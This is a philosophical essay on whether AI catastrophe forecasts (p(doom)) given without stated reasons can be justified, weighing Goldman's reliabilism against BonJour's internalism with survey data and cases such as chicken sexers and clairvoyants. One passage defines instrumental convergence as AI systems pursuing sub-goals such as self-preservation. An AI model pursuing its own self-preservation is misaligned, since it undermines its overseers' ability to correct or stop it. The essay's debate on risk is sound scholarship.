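# Reliabilism, internalism and AI catastrophe forecasts made without stated reasons

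## The forecaster who gives a number but no reasons

Epistemologists have disagreed since the 1970s about what makes a belief justified. Internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief must be in the believer's mind or something she could discover by reflection. Externalists deny this. The best known of them, reliabilists, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer knows nothing about that process. Both sides have mostly argued over small cases, such as a glance out of the window, a remembered breakfast, or workers who sort newly hatched chicks by sex but cannot say how they do it. Forecasts of AI catastrophe raise the same issue with more at stake. People who work on AI often put a probability on such a catastrophe, which they call p(doom), and some of them cannot say what they base it on.

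Suppose a researcher has worked on the safety of AI systems for fifteen years. A colleague asks her how likely an AI catastrophe is this century, and she answers "about 10%". She has no model, base rate or argument that produces that figure. She has read most of the literature, watched several generations of systems arrive and heard the objections and the replies, and 10% is where she has settled. She did not pick the number at random. She would reject 1% as too low and 50% as too high, and she gave much the same answer last year.

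The researcher is invented, but Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is in a similar position. He puts the risk at 10% to 20%, and according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) he told CNN that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling." In September 2026 he said on the BBC's *Newsnight* that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, but that 10% seemed to him not unreasonable (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He went on to give reasons for worry, listing engineered viruses and devastating cyberattacks and pointing out that humans have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. But by his own account, he can't explain why those reasons support 10% rather than 3% or 30%. He is a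 less extreme case than the invented researcher, and probably a more common one.

### What the published numbers cover

Other people's figures run from almost nothing to near certainty, and they refer to different events. Some are for human extinction. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports two more extinction estimates. They come from interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published with current and former employees of the large AI laboratories. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind, gave about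 one half. Palisade concedes that its interviewees are not a representative sample.

Other forecasts are vaguer about the event. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99% for "doom". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control.

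The largest recent sample comes from AI Impacts, a group that has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question from the previous round, when the median was 5%, and that question sets no deadline. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts warns that expert opinion may be inaccurate on a risk without precedent.

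The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves the psychologist Philip Tetlock and uses AI systems as forecasters, gives estimates at the low end. Harford reports that the AI systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Human superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, went lower still in a 2022 tournament, with 0.4% for extinction alone. The forum exchange *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* disputes that figure.

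Some of this disagreement comes from the definitions. One person could consistently hold both Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10%, since things can go very badly without everyone dying. But anyone who gives more than a 10% chance to all humans dying by 2036 must give at least that chance to a billion people dying by 2050, because the first event would include the second. Hubinger and the AI forecasters therefore contradict each other, and clearer definitions would not reconcile them.

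Forecasts vary widely even among people who answered the same question. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to the percentiles in Hanania, *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. If these people all absorbed their field and then settled on a number, that process does not lead everyone to similar estimates.

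Perhaps they have not all learned the same things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. Of all the experts surveyed, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Someone who trusts our researcher's long exposure to the field will take the link between familiarity and concern as a sign that exposure teaches people something about the risk. But we would equally expect that link if people who were already worried went into safety work and learned its vocabulary there. In that case, our researcher's fifteen years in the field may have brought like-minded company rather than evidence. Safety researchers made up only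 9% of Field's sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme, so we cannot tell from his survey which explanation is right.

### Grounds she has, grounds she can reach, grounds she can state

The researcher's 10% is a credence of 0.1. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. If the colleague insisted on a yes or a no, the researcher would presumably say that no catastrophe will come. Unlike that plain belief, her credence would not be true or false, whether or not a catastrophe came.

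A belief or credence is justified when it is a good one to hold from the point of view of getting at the truth. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) gives as clear examples scientific beliefs based on a careful look at the evidence and a vivid memory of this morning's breakfast. Beliefs that come from wishful thinking, bias or shoddy guesswork are not justified. Most philosophers accept that a justified belief can be false. Being right doesn't make a belief justified either, so a catastrophe in 2060 would not by itself show that the researcher's number was justified.

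A ground is whatever a belief or credence in fact rests on, whether or not its holder can identify it. Every credence has a ground, even if it is a poor one, such as a mood or an overheard number. A ground is accessible if the holder can become aware of it by reflection alone, and statable if she can put it into words for someone else. These are easy to confuse because we usually find out what a person's view rests on by asking her.

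A woman hears footsteps on the stairs and knows they are her sister's. On reflection, she can recognise that she is going by their rhythm, but she could not describe it well enough for a stranger to pick out the sister from a dozen people climbing the same stairs. Her ground is accessible to her, but she cannot state it. The AI researcher may be in the same position. On reflection, she may be able to call to mind what moves her, such as a similarity in how successive control techniques have failed, but be unable to describe it in a way that lets an outsider see it. How much she can state also depends on her listener, since a colleague with the same fifteen years of experience might need only a few words.

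She may instead look for her reasons and find only the number and a feeling that it is about right. Her reading has influenced her judgement, but she cannot tell how. Amia Srinivasan has described such a case, which Clayton Littlejohn retells in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She goes back over the evening and cannot find a remark or gesture to support this; she "just knows". The host is in fact racist, and Nour has unconsciously picked up his subtle cues, so she has a ground for her belief that she cannot identify by reflection alone.

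The colleague therefore cannot tell from the researcher's silence which of these conditions she is in, and a fluent answer would not have settled what her number rests on either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. For 76% of the 1,943 conclusions they extracted, the supporting argument contained at least one premise that the speaker never voiced. Speakers left out value judgements and definitions most often, and current facts seldom. This is weak evidence of hidden grounds, since the models supplied the missing premises on the assumption that each speaker was coherent, and many speakers could no doubt have supplied them if the interviewer had asked. Koçak and her co-authors also caution that the reasoning a person expresses need not be the reasoning that produced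 the opinion. This matters more here, because people can settle on a number first and compose an argument for it afterwards.

### Internalism and externalism

In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee describe the two positions as views about which states, events and conditions can contribute to justification. Internalism comes in two forms. In the access form, only what the believer can reach by reflection contributes. In the mentalist form, which Feldman and Conee favour, only the believer's mental life contributes, so two people who are alike in every relevant mental respect are justified in the same beliefs.

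These forms of internalism can give different results for Nour and for the forecaster. The cues Nour registered unconsciously are part of her mental life, so a mentalist can count them in her favour. An access internalist cannot, because Nour has no access to them. But a mentalist doesn't have to count them. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that mentalists may prefer to treat some parts of a person's mental life as irrelevant to justification.

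Access internalists disagree about what a believer must have access to. Some require access only to her grounds, while others also require access to the fact that those grounds are good enough. Hinton could meet the first requirement, since he can name what worries him. He would have trouble meeting the second, because he says that nobody knows how to get from such worries to an estimate.

Externalism denies internalism, so it holds that facts the believer cannot reach by reflection can help to justify her belief. Two forecasters might have the same memories, the same habits of thought and the same settled sense that the risk is about 10%. One spent fifteen years reading honest experimental results. The other read results that someone had skilfully fabricated, and she never had cause to suspect the fraud. An internalist of either form has to treat them alike. An externalist can hold that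 only the reader of honest results is justified. Process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, offers one explanation of why. Because externalism only denies internalism, it also includes mixed views, on which the believer needs both accessible grounds and something beyond them.

Neither reliabilism nor internalism requires the forecaster to win an argument. Being justified is a condition a person is in, while justifying a claim is something she does, usually for an audience, and she can be justified without being able to justify her claim. A truthful witness who falls apart under cross-examination is still entitled to believe what she saw. Many internalists accept that some beliefs need no supporting argument, such as a person's knowledge of what she is thinking at this moment. Access internalists do require that the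 forecaster can find her ground when she looks for it, but she might be able to do that and still have nothing useful to tell her colleague.

Having good grounds for a credence also differs from basing the credence on them. In Littlejohn's example, Alice has evidence that supports the belief that house prices will rise, but she has never thought the evidence through. She has propositional justification for the belief. To have doxastic justification, she would have to hold the belief and base it on the right grounds. The researcher could have the first kind of justification without the second. Her fifteen years of experience might amply support 10%, while she got the figure from hearing it around the office. Hubinger, Nanda and Hinton all give figures around 10%, which is also the median of the AI Impacts survey. They could all be responding to the same evidence, or "ten per cent" could be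 what people say when they mean that something is unlikely but still frightening.

### Four questions about one number

The colleague's "why?" can be a way of asking several things, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

The most basic question is whether the researcher is justified in her credence of 0.1. Internalists and externalists disagree directly about this, and the answer depends on what her credence is based on and whether she must have access to that basis.

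We can also ask whether the researcher is justified in thinking that she is justified. On a reliabilist view, a chick-sorter with an excellent eye who has never learned how his sorting turned out might hold justified beliefs about the chicks but have no good reason to think they are justified. The researcher's position is harder than his, because he could check the chicks once they have grown.

The colleague, or anyone else, might be entitled to use the forecaster's number even if an internalist would say she is not entitled to hold it. People rely on a thermometer, which has no reasons for its reading, because they have reasons of their own to trust it. Similarly, the colleague might have good evidence that her judgement is sound when she has none herself. Conversely, she might have excellent grounds that are all private, leaving him with no basis for relying on her number.

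In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers who act on a forecaster's probabilities must be able to explain them to the public. If they are right, a minister could reasonably trust the researcher's 10% and still not be justified in restricting people's freedom because of it.

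## Why reliabilists hold that hidden grounds can justify a forecast

A reliabilist can tell the colleague that the researcher may be justified in her 10% forecast even if she never finds out what it rests on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey held, in a note published posthumously in 1931, that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and produced by a reliable process. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) set out a theory of justification based on reliability, and many epistemologists later saw it as a turning point.

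### Goldman's argument

Goldman wants to explain what makes a belief justified without using notions such as "good grounds" or "reason to believe", which already contain the idea of justification. Utilitarians similarly explain what makes an act right by talking only about happiness. He starts by looking for counterexamples to older proposals. On one proposal, a belief is justified if the believer cannot doubt it. But during Watergate someone may have been so in awe of the presidency that no evidence could make him doubt Nixon's honesty, and that did not justify his trust in Nixon. On another proposal, a belief is justified if nobody could hold it and be wrong. Every mathematical truth passes that test, so a person's belief in a difficult theorem would count as justified even if he held it only because he was confused.

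These proposals leave out what causes the belief, and in each counterexample the belief has a bad cause. Goldman concludes that a theory of justification has to specify which causes are good, including those that sustain a belief after it forms.

Goldman notes that confused reasoning, wishful thinking, emotional attachment, hunches, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce beliefs that we call unjustified, while ordinary perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce beliefs that we call justified. The processes in the first group often lead to error and those in the second mostly lead to truth, and he proposes that this difference in reliability explains the difference in justification. He adds that more reliable processes produce more justified beliefs. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is more justified in believing that he saw one than someone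 who glimpsed it far away, and beliefs formed from good looks are also more often true.

Evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified if the believer's total evidence supports it, can accept both lists and say that the good processes are the ones that respond to evidence. To choose between this explanation and the reliabilist one, we need cases in which a reliable process operates and the believer has no evidence she can produce.

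### The conditions a belief has to meet

Goldman's theory has one rule for beliefs that do not derive from other beliefs and another for beliefs that do. The first rule, the base clause, says that if a reliable process that takes no beliefs as inputs directly produces a belief, that belief is justified. For example, someone sees a dog and comes to believe that there is a dog. The process need not be perfect. Goldman sets no minimum success rate because he thinks our ordinary idea of justification is vague on this point, though the Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that the rate must be well above half.

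Reasoning needs a different rule, because even perfect logic will usually lead to false conclusions if it starts from false premises. Goldman therefore asks whether reasoning is conditionally reliable, meaning that enough of its conclusions are true when its inputs are true. A belief reached by reasoning is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from are justified. Those beliefs may rest on earlier ones, but the chain has to begin with a process such as perception, so whether a belief is justified now depends on its whole history. Goldman contrasts this with theories on which only the believer's current state of mind counts.

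Goldman then adds a condition to deal with defeaters, which remove a justification the believer would otherwise have. In his example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of it. Jones goes on believing what he remembers. His memory is reliable, but most people would say that his beliefs are no longer justified. Goldman explains that Jones could and should have taken account of what his parents said, and would then have given up the beliefs. So a belief that comes from a reliable process is justified only if the believer has no other reliable process available that would have led her to drop it. Such processes include recalling what one has already learned and working out what follows from it, but Goldman does not require people always to look for new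 evidence. He admits that "available" is vague, and critics have found other problems with the condition.

None of these conditions requires the believer to know, or even to believe, that her process is reliable. Goldman considers adding such a requirement to deal with Jones and decides against it. If the believer had to be justified in thinking her process reliable, the explanation of "justified" would use the word itself. If she merely had to think it reliable, Jones's beliefs would still count as justified, because he trusts his memories completely. Goldman also considers requiring that this further belief come from a reliable process, but then animals and young children could have no justified beliefs, since they have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from.

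A person usually cannot discover by reflection that her belief-forming process is reliable. Beddor points out that vision would be unreliable in a world full of mirages and optical illusions, and that people there could not learn this just by examining their own minds.

### Children, animals and forgotten evidence

A two-year-old who sees a dog in the garden is surely justified in believing that a dog is there, even though she could not defend the belief by explaining that her eyes work well in daylight. Similarly, few adults could say what features they use to recognise a chair or a tiger.

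These cases count against internalists who require a believer to have access to the fact that her grounds are good. They count less against internalists who require access only to the grounds, because the child is aware of her visual experience of a dog. Forgotten evidence is a harder problem for these internalists. Suppose that two women believe that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809. One learned it at school from a good textbook. The other once guessed the date to fill a gap in a quiz and came to believe she knew it. Both have long forgotten where they got the date, and it now feels equally familiar to them. Goldman holds that memory can preserve the justification a belief had when its holder first formed it, even if she can no longer justify it. He can therefore say that the first woman is justified and the second is not. An internalist who considers only what the women can find by reflection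 has to judge them alike.

An internalist might reply that they deserve the same verdict, since each is doing the best she can with an apparent memory. But if the feeling of remembering is enough to justify a belief, a guess can become justified because the guesser forgets that it was one, and if the feeling is not enough, most of what people learned at school is unjustified.

In *Elusive knowledge*, David Lewis (1996) agrees that people who have forgotten their reasons still know what they learned, but he concludes from this that knowledge does not always require justification. An internalist could likewise say that the first woman knows Lincoln's birth date but that her belief is not justified. Goldman's 1979 theory makes justification necessary for knowledge, so the cases are most persuasive to readers who share that assumption.

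### The chicken sexer

Philosophers' favourite example of a reliable believer without reasons is the chicken sexer, who separates newly hatched female chicks from males. In the philosophers' version, she looks at each chick and sorts nearly all of them correctly, but has no idea how she does it. In some versions, she thinks she is using sight when she is really using another sense. If she is justified in believing that a chick is male, a believer can be justified without an accessible ground.

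Real chicken sexers do say something like this. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one who recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". But Horsey argues that judgements which seem to come all at once usually depend on particular cues that people process unconsciously. Skilled readers, for instance, feel that they take in whole words at a glance. Yet in experiments, people asked whether a word named a flower often accepted "rows", which suggests that they were converting letters to sounds without noticing.

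In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) looked for the cue that chick sexers use. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in fifty years and spent about half a second looking at each. When they asked him to circle the important part in pictures of chicks' genitals, he circled a pinhead-sized bump that sexers call the bead. Biederman and Shiffrar noticed that it was convex in males and flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some other sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

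They then tested whether novices could use the cue. Thirty-six students and academics sorted eighteen pictures by sex. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a different order. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% among those who read the sheet and fell from 59% to 54.1% among the rest. Five professionals, with 24 years' experience on average, got 72% of the same pictures right. After the instructions, the novices' mistakes also matched the professionals' more closely, with the correlation across pictures rising from 0.21 to 0.82.

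This result does not show that a minute's reading can replace a career. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type is, the professionals' score rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. A photograph can also make a concave bead look convex, while a sexer with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape change. The professionals reported reaching about 99% at work. These reports are fairly credible because hatcheries paid by results and so kept records. However, the Poultry Science Association's *Interpretive Summaries* describe a new imaging system with 79% accuracy as comparable to traditional sexing. Accuracy in ordinary hatcheries may therefore be lower than the philosophers' example suggests.

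Real chicken sexers are less mysterious than the one in the philosophers' example. They use a cue that other people can largely put into words and teach. *Excess Cockerels in the Context of Legal Regulations, Animal Welfare*, a review of the industry, notes that an anatomical description still guides professional training. But the example still matters, because none of the sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training, yet they sorted chicks accurately. If their beliefs were justified before anyone drew the diagram, something other than the diagram justified them.

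How the sexers acquired their skill matters more for the forecaster. They trained on live birds while experts checked their answers, and took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy. When they disagreed about a chick, they cut it open to check. At one hatchery in the 1960s, sexers earned a cent for each correct bird and lost 35 cents for each mistake. Long exposure alone had not been enough, since people had kept poultry for thousands of years before Japanese researchers found a way to sex day-old chicks in the 1920s. Horsey's explanation is that people learn unconscious cues only if something draws their attention to the right features, and nothing about a chick does this naturally.

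### The researcher's defence

A reliabilist can defend the AI researcher's forecast without crediting her with a special faculty. Suppose that over fifteen years she formed thousands of beliefs about her field by reading careful reports and talking to people with first-hand knowledge. She learned that a method for controlling AI systems worked on small models and failed on larger ones, that a laboratory delayed a safety test to meet a launch date, and that a much-repeated argument for doom contained a mistake. Each belief moved her estimate of the chance of catastrophe slightly up or down. She has since forgotten most of them but still holds the resulting estimate of 10%.

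If the researcher weighed each item sensibly, her estimate has the kind of history that Goldman requires for justification. She can't explain the estimate because she has forgotten her reasons, but forgetting them does not make the original evidence any worse. A newcomer who read one persuasive article last night can explain his view much better. It would be strange if that alone made him better justified, when the researcher may well have read the same article years ago, along with the best replies to it.

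The chick sexers' case is also a reason for the researcher not to assume that her grounds will stay hidden. Carlson could point to the place he looked at, but other people worked out which difference in shape mattered. Someone who asked the researcher about many imaginary cases, and noted which details changed her estimate, might learn what she relies on before she does. Finding her cue would not establish that it is a good one, whereas Biederman and Shiffrar could test theirs by comparing the shape of the bead with the sex of the chick.

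### What the defence depends on

Goldman lists hunches and guesswork as faulty processes because they often turn out wrong, so he would have to know how well the researcher's way of arriving at a number works before he could say whether it belongs on the list. Critics can quote the list against her because Hinton calls such probabilities gut feelings, which sound like hunches. But "gut feeling" describes how the number feels to the person who has it. A guess and a judgement based on forgotten evidence may feel the same, and chicken sexers also call their judgements intuition.

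Unlike the child's belief about the dog, her forecast also depends on other beliefs, about what present systems can do, how fast they are improving and how companies behave under pressure. On Goldman's theory, reasoning well from these beliefs is not enough if she got them from rumour or company publicity. He allows that someone who reasons well from unjustified beliefs has done as well as could be expected given those beliefs, but he regards this as a lesser kind of justification that is not enough for knowledge.

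The distinction between inputs and reasoning also suggests two possible explanations for the wide spread of answers in the AI Impacts survey. The respondents may have started from different beliefs, as Field's finding about familiarity with AI safety might suggest. Or they may have started from much the same beliefs and turned them into very different numbers, in which case their method is not conditionally reliable for most of them. A researcher who had learned only good information would then still need to be one of the exceptions for the forecast to be justified.

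Long chains of reasoning are a further problem because, as Goldman concedes in a note, a series of fairly reliable steps can be very unreliable as a whole. If ten steps are each 90% reliable and their errors are independent, all ten go right only about 35% of the time, yet the final belief would still be justified under his clauses. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that a stricter theory might avoid it. A forecast of AI catastrophe may involve a long series of judgements about future systems, the people who deploy them and how governments respond, so it needs the stricter theory.

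Some reliabilists would ask more of a forecaster than a reliable process. Jack Lyons, in *Goldman on Evidence and Reliability*, argues that ordinary people cannot be justified in certain beliefs without other beliefs to support them, however reliable the process that produced them. One of his examples is a forecast that the Republicans will take the Senate at the next election. He imagines Sarah, who reads that Sacagawea joined the Lewis and Clark expedition in November 1804 and had a six-month-old baby the following August. Anyone can work out that Sacagawea was pregnant when she joined. Sarah reaches that conclusion by the same steps, but unconsciously, because a surgeon secretly altered her brain the night before. She has no beliefs about when the baby was born or how long a pregnancy lasts. Lyons thinks she is not justified, although the process is as reliable as ours.

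If Lyons is right, the researcher needs beliefs about AI that support a figure of about 10%, and a reliable process that bypassed them would not be enough. He allows that beliefs stored in memory may not need such support. That would cover the researcher while she is only remembering an earlier estimate, but not when a new system comes out and she revises 10% to 12%, because the new figure is not a memory.

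Forgetting causes another problem. If one of the studies that influenced her turns out to be fraudulent, she can't correct for its effect, because she no longer knows that the study influenced her. Jones at least knew which memories his parents had called into question.

The researcher already has some reason for doubt, since she knows that people with similar experience give very different numbers. Under Goldman's condition on defeaters, her credence is unjustified if using that knowledge properly would make her abandon it, even if she is in fact reliable. She could answer that the disagreement proves only that many of her colleagues are wrong, but each of them could say the same about her.

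Goldman's theory is about beliefs that are true or false, so a reliabilist needs another measure of success for a credence of 0.1. Even with one, the reliabilist has shown only that the researcher is justified if her process is reliable, her inputs are justified and she has no defeater. A reliabilist could defend LeCun's low estimate in the same way if he could give no reasons for it, and likewise Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

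## Why internalists demand reasons the forecaster can reach

On the reliabilist view, LeCun, Yampolskiy or our researcher could be justified without being able to tell that he or she was the reliable one. Internalists object that a forecaster who cannot tell her number from a stray guess, however carefully she reflects, should not believe it. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour gave this argument its best-known form in a 1980 paper and developed it in his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*.

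BonJour starts from the idea that the purpose of having beliefs is to reach the truth. We usually can't make our beliefs true just by trying, but we can, in the long run, make sure that we hold only those we have good reason to think true. Someone who accepts a belief without such a reason is neglecting the pursuit of truth. BonJour calls this "epistemically irresponsible" and takes avoiding it to be the core of justification. The reason must also be the believer's own, so our researcher would not be helped by a psychologist who had studied her and had an excellent reason to trust her.

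Alvin Plantinga objects in *BonJourian Coherentism* that a malfunctioning mind could leave even a perfectly responsible person with beliefs that fall far short of knowledge. This shows only that responsibility is not sufficient for knowledge. BonJour's case against the forecaster requires responsibility to be necessary, and he argues for that with a series of examples about clairvoyants.

### Norman and the other clairvoyants

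Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, reviews three clairvoyance cases from BonJour's 1985 book. Each clairvoyant correctly believes that the President is in New York. Samantha, who has no reason to think she has the power, ignores good evidence that he is somewhere else. Casper has often tried to confirm his power and failed. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that no such power exists. BonJour thinks none of the three is justified, even though their clairvoyance works. An externalist can agree with him by adding the condition that the believer must have no good reason to think her belief is false or its source is unreliable.

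BonJour designed Norman to meet this condition. *Knowledge and Reliability* (Nagel, 2012) quotes the case in its 1980 wording. Under conditions that usually obtain, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of such a power or his having it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City, again with no evidence either way. The belief is true, and it comes from his clairvoyance under conditions in which it is completely reliable.

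BonJour asks whether Norman believes that he is clairvoyant. If he does, that belief is irrational because he has no reason for it. His belief about where the President is would then be irrational too, if he would give it up on losing faith in his power. If Norman doesn't believe he is clairvoyant, he can see no way that he could know where the President is, and BonJour asks why he doesn't dismiss the belief as "an unfounded hunch". BonJour concludes that Norman is irresponsible in either case, and therefore unjustified.

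BonJour adds a test about betting. Suppose Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and he has to bet on either that belief or his belief about the President. BonJour thinks it would be rational for him to bet on the Attorney General, even though his belief about the President comes from an infallible source. Someone who knew about Norman's power could treat him like a thermometer and bet on the President, but Norman can't treat himself that way because he doesn't know he has the power.

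BonJour also compares Norman with a person whose action has the best possible results although he expected it to do harm. We would not call this person morally justified, and BonJour thinks externalists make a similar mistake when they call a belief justified because it was reliably formed. But the comparison fits Maud better than Norman, because the person who expected harm had a reason not to act, while Norman has no reason to think he is wrong.

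The philosopher Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, denies that people have any duty to reflect on where their beliefs come from. Most of us can tell without looking whether our legs are slightly apart. We do it with proprioception, a sense many people have never heard of, and nobody is irresponsible for trusting it. An internalist could reply that we have all looked down thousands of times and found our legs where we thought they were, so we have a record of success even if we have no theory, whereas Norman has neither a record nor a theory.

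### Truetemp and what readers say about him

In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), Keith Lehrer replaces the psychic power with a machine. A surgeon secretly implants in Mr Truetemp's head a device that measures the temperature accurately and gives him the corresponding thoughts. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer, and the device makes him accept the thoughts without reflection. He accepts that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer asks whether Truetemp knows this and answers, "Surely not."

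Beddor points out that ordinary people cannot tell the temperature to the exact degree, and Truetemp has no reason to think he is different, so his thought should strike him as suspiciously precise. Similarly, the researcher may have good reason to think that someone with her experience can tell a serious risk from a negligible one, but it is less clear why she should think anyone can tell a 10% risk from a 6% one.

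Lehrer's argument relies on readers sharing his verdict. In 2008 Stacey Swain and her co-authors reported that readers' verdicts depend on what they have just read. In their version, a falling rock knocks out a man called Charles and leaves him, without his knowing it, always right about the temperature. Readers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that Charles knows it is 71 degrees. The average rating was 2.8 among those who read his story first, 2.4 among those who had just read about a chemist who clearly knew something, and 3.2 among those who had just read about a man guessing coin flips. Swain and her co-authors concluded that philosophers should not use such unstable judgements as evidence against reliabilism.

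The effect has not held up well. In *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019), Ziółkowski reports failed attempts to reproduce it. A later team tried again online with 1,626 people, about seven times as many as in the original experiment. The averages were 3.61 for Charles's story alone, 3.47 after the chemist and 3.53 after the coin flips. In a yes-or-no version with 740 people, 39% of those who read only Charles's story said he knew, compared with 57% of those who read about the coin flips first. But in another experiment with 555 people and a story almost identical to Lehrer's, the figures were 61% alone, 65% after a clear case of knowledge and 68% after the coin flips. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

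Readers' judgements therefore seem fairly stable, but they differ from Lehrer's. Most people who read something close to his text said that the man knows the temperature. Internalists can answer that the team left out people with philosophy degrees, and that others may say "he knows" when they only mean "he is always right". The experiments also asked about knowledge rather than justification. Even so, internalists can't assume that others share Lehrer's verdict, and they need to support it with BonJour's argument about responsibility or something like it.

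### Nagel's explanation of the clairvoyance cases

Goldman shares the feeling that the clairvoyant and Truetemp lack knowledge. He suggests that we judge beliefs by comparing how they were formed with familiar good and bad ways of forming beliefs, such as seeing clearly and wishful thinking, and that clairvoyance matches none of the good ones. Nagel replies that this would explain why we have no opinion about such cases, but not why we have a negative one.

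She looks instead at how the stories describe the believers. A thought about the temperature occurs to Truetemp, and then he accepts it. Accepting a thought, in the ordinary sense, is slow, conscious thinking, more like long division than recognising a face, and it works well only if we have the right material consciously in mind. Someone who accepts a strange thought with nothing in mind to support it is using a method that often leads to error, even if an excellent device produced the thought. On this reading, people who disapprove of Truetemp are noticing that he is unreliable, and a reliabilist can agree with them.

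Norman's story does not at first have him reflect on his belief. Nagel observes that BonJour criticises him only for what he would be doing if he reflected and kept the belief, never for forming it. Once we picture Norman searching in vain for a reason, we find it hard to imagine him not searching, and so we judge him as though he were. Nagel thinks there is nothing wrong with having a hunch, though there may be something wrong with endorsing it on reflection.

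This defence works better for a child who sees a dog than for the forecaster. A colleague has asked the researcher why she says 10%, and she has looked for an answer. If she now stands by the figure, she is doing the kind of thinking that Nagel herself says depends on what is consciously available. Nagel does not require proof of accuracy here, since the feelings of ease and familiarity we use to judge when to trust our memory may be enough. But she also cites evidence that such feelings become useful because we learn which of them go with correct answers. The researcher has never found out whether an estimate of the chance of catastrophe was correct, so she has had no opportunity to learn this.

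### The new evil demon and evidentialism

BonJour and Lehrer argue that reliability is not enough for justification. Stewart Cohen argued in 1984 that it is not necessary either, using a case known as the new evil demon problem. In Beddor's version, a demon causes all of Renée's experiences. Her perception is almost always wrong, and when she seems to pick up her coffee cup, there is no cup. Yet her experiences are just like ours, and most people think she is as justified as we are in believing there is a cup in front of her. The case of the forecaster who read skilfully fabricated research is a less extreme version of Renée's. If Renée is justified, it is hard to see why this forecaster would be less justified than the one who read honest results.

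Some externalists reply that Renée is blameless but not justified, like a driver who breaks the speed limit because his speedometer has failed without warning. Beddor doubts this, because she would be wrong to conclude that there is no coffee, and suspending judgement does not seem right either. Other reliabilists judge her perception by how well it would do in normal conditions, meaning those in which it can do what it evolved to do. This may explain why Renée is justified, but it offers little to a forecaster. Our ancestors' eyes helped them survive by getting things right, whereas no such history has shaped anyone's ability to forecast AI catastrophe.

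Evidentialists have a simpler explanation. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman hold that a person's ultimate evidence consists of her experiences. Renée has the same experiences as an ordinary coffee drinker, so she has the same evidence and the same justification. In *Internalism Defended* they support the internalist part of this view by comparing pairs of people. Bob and Ray, sitting in an air-conditioned lobby, both believe that it is hot today because they read a forecast in yesterday's paper. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat, and his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. The change is in Bob's mind, and Feldman and Conee argue that differences in justification always come from mental differences.

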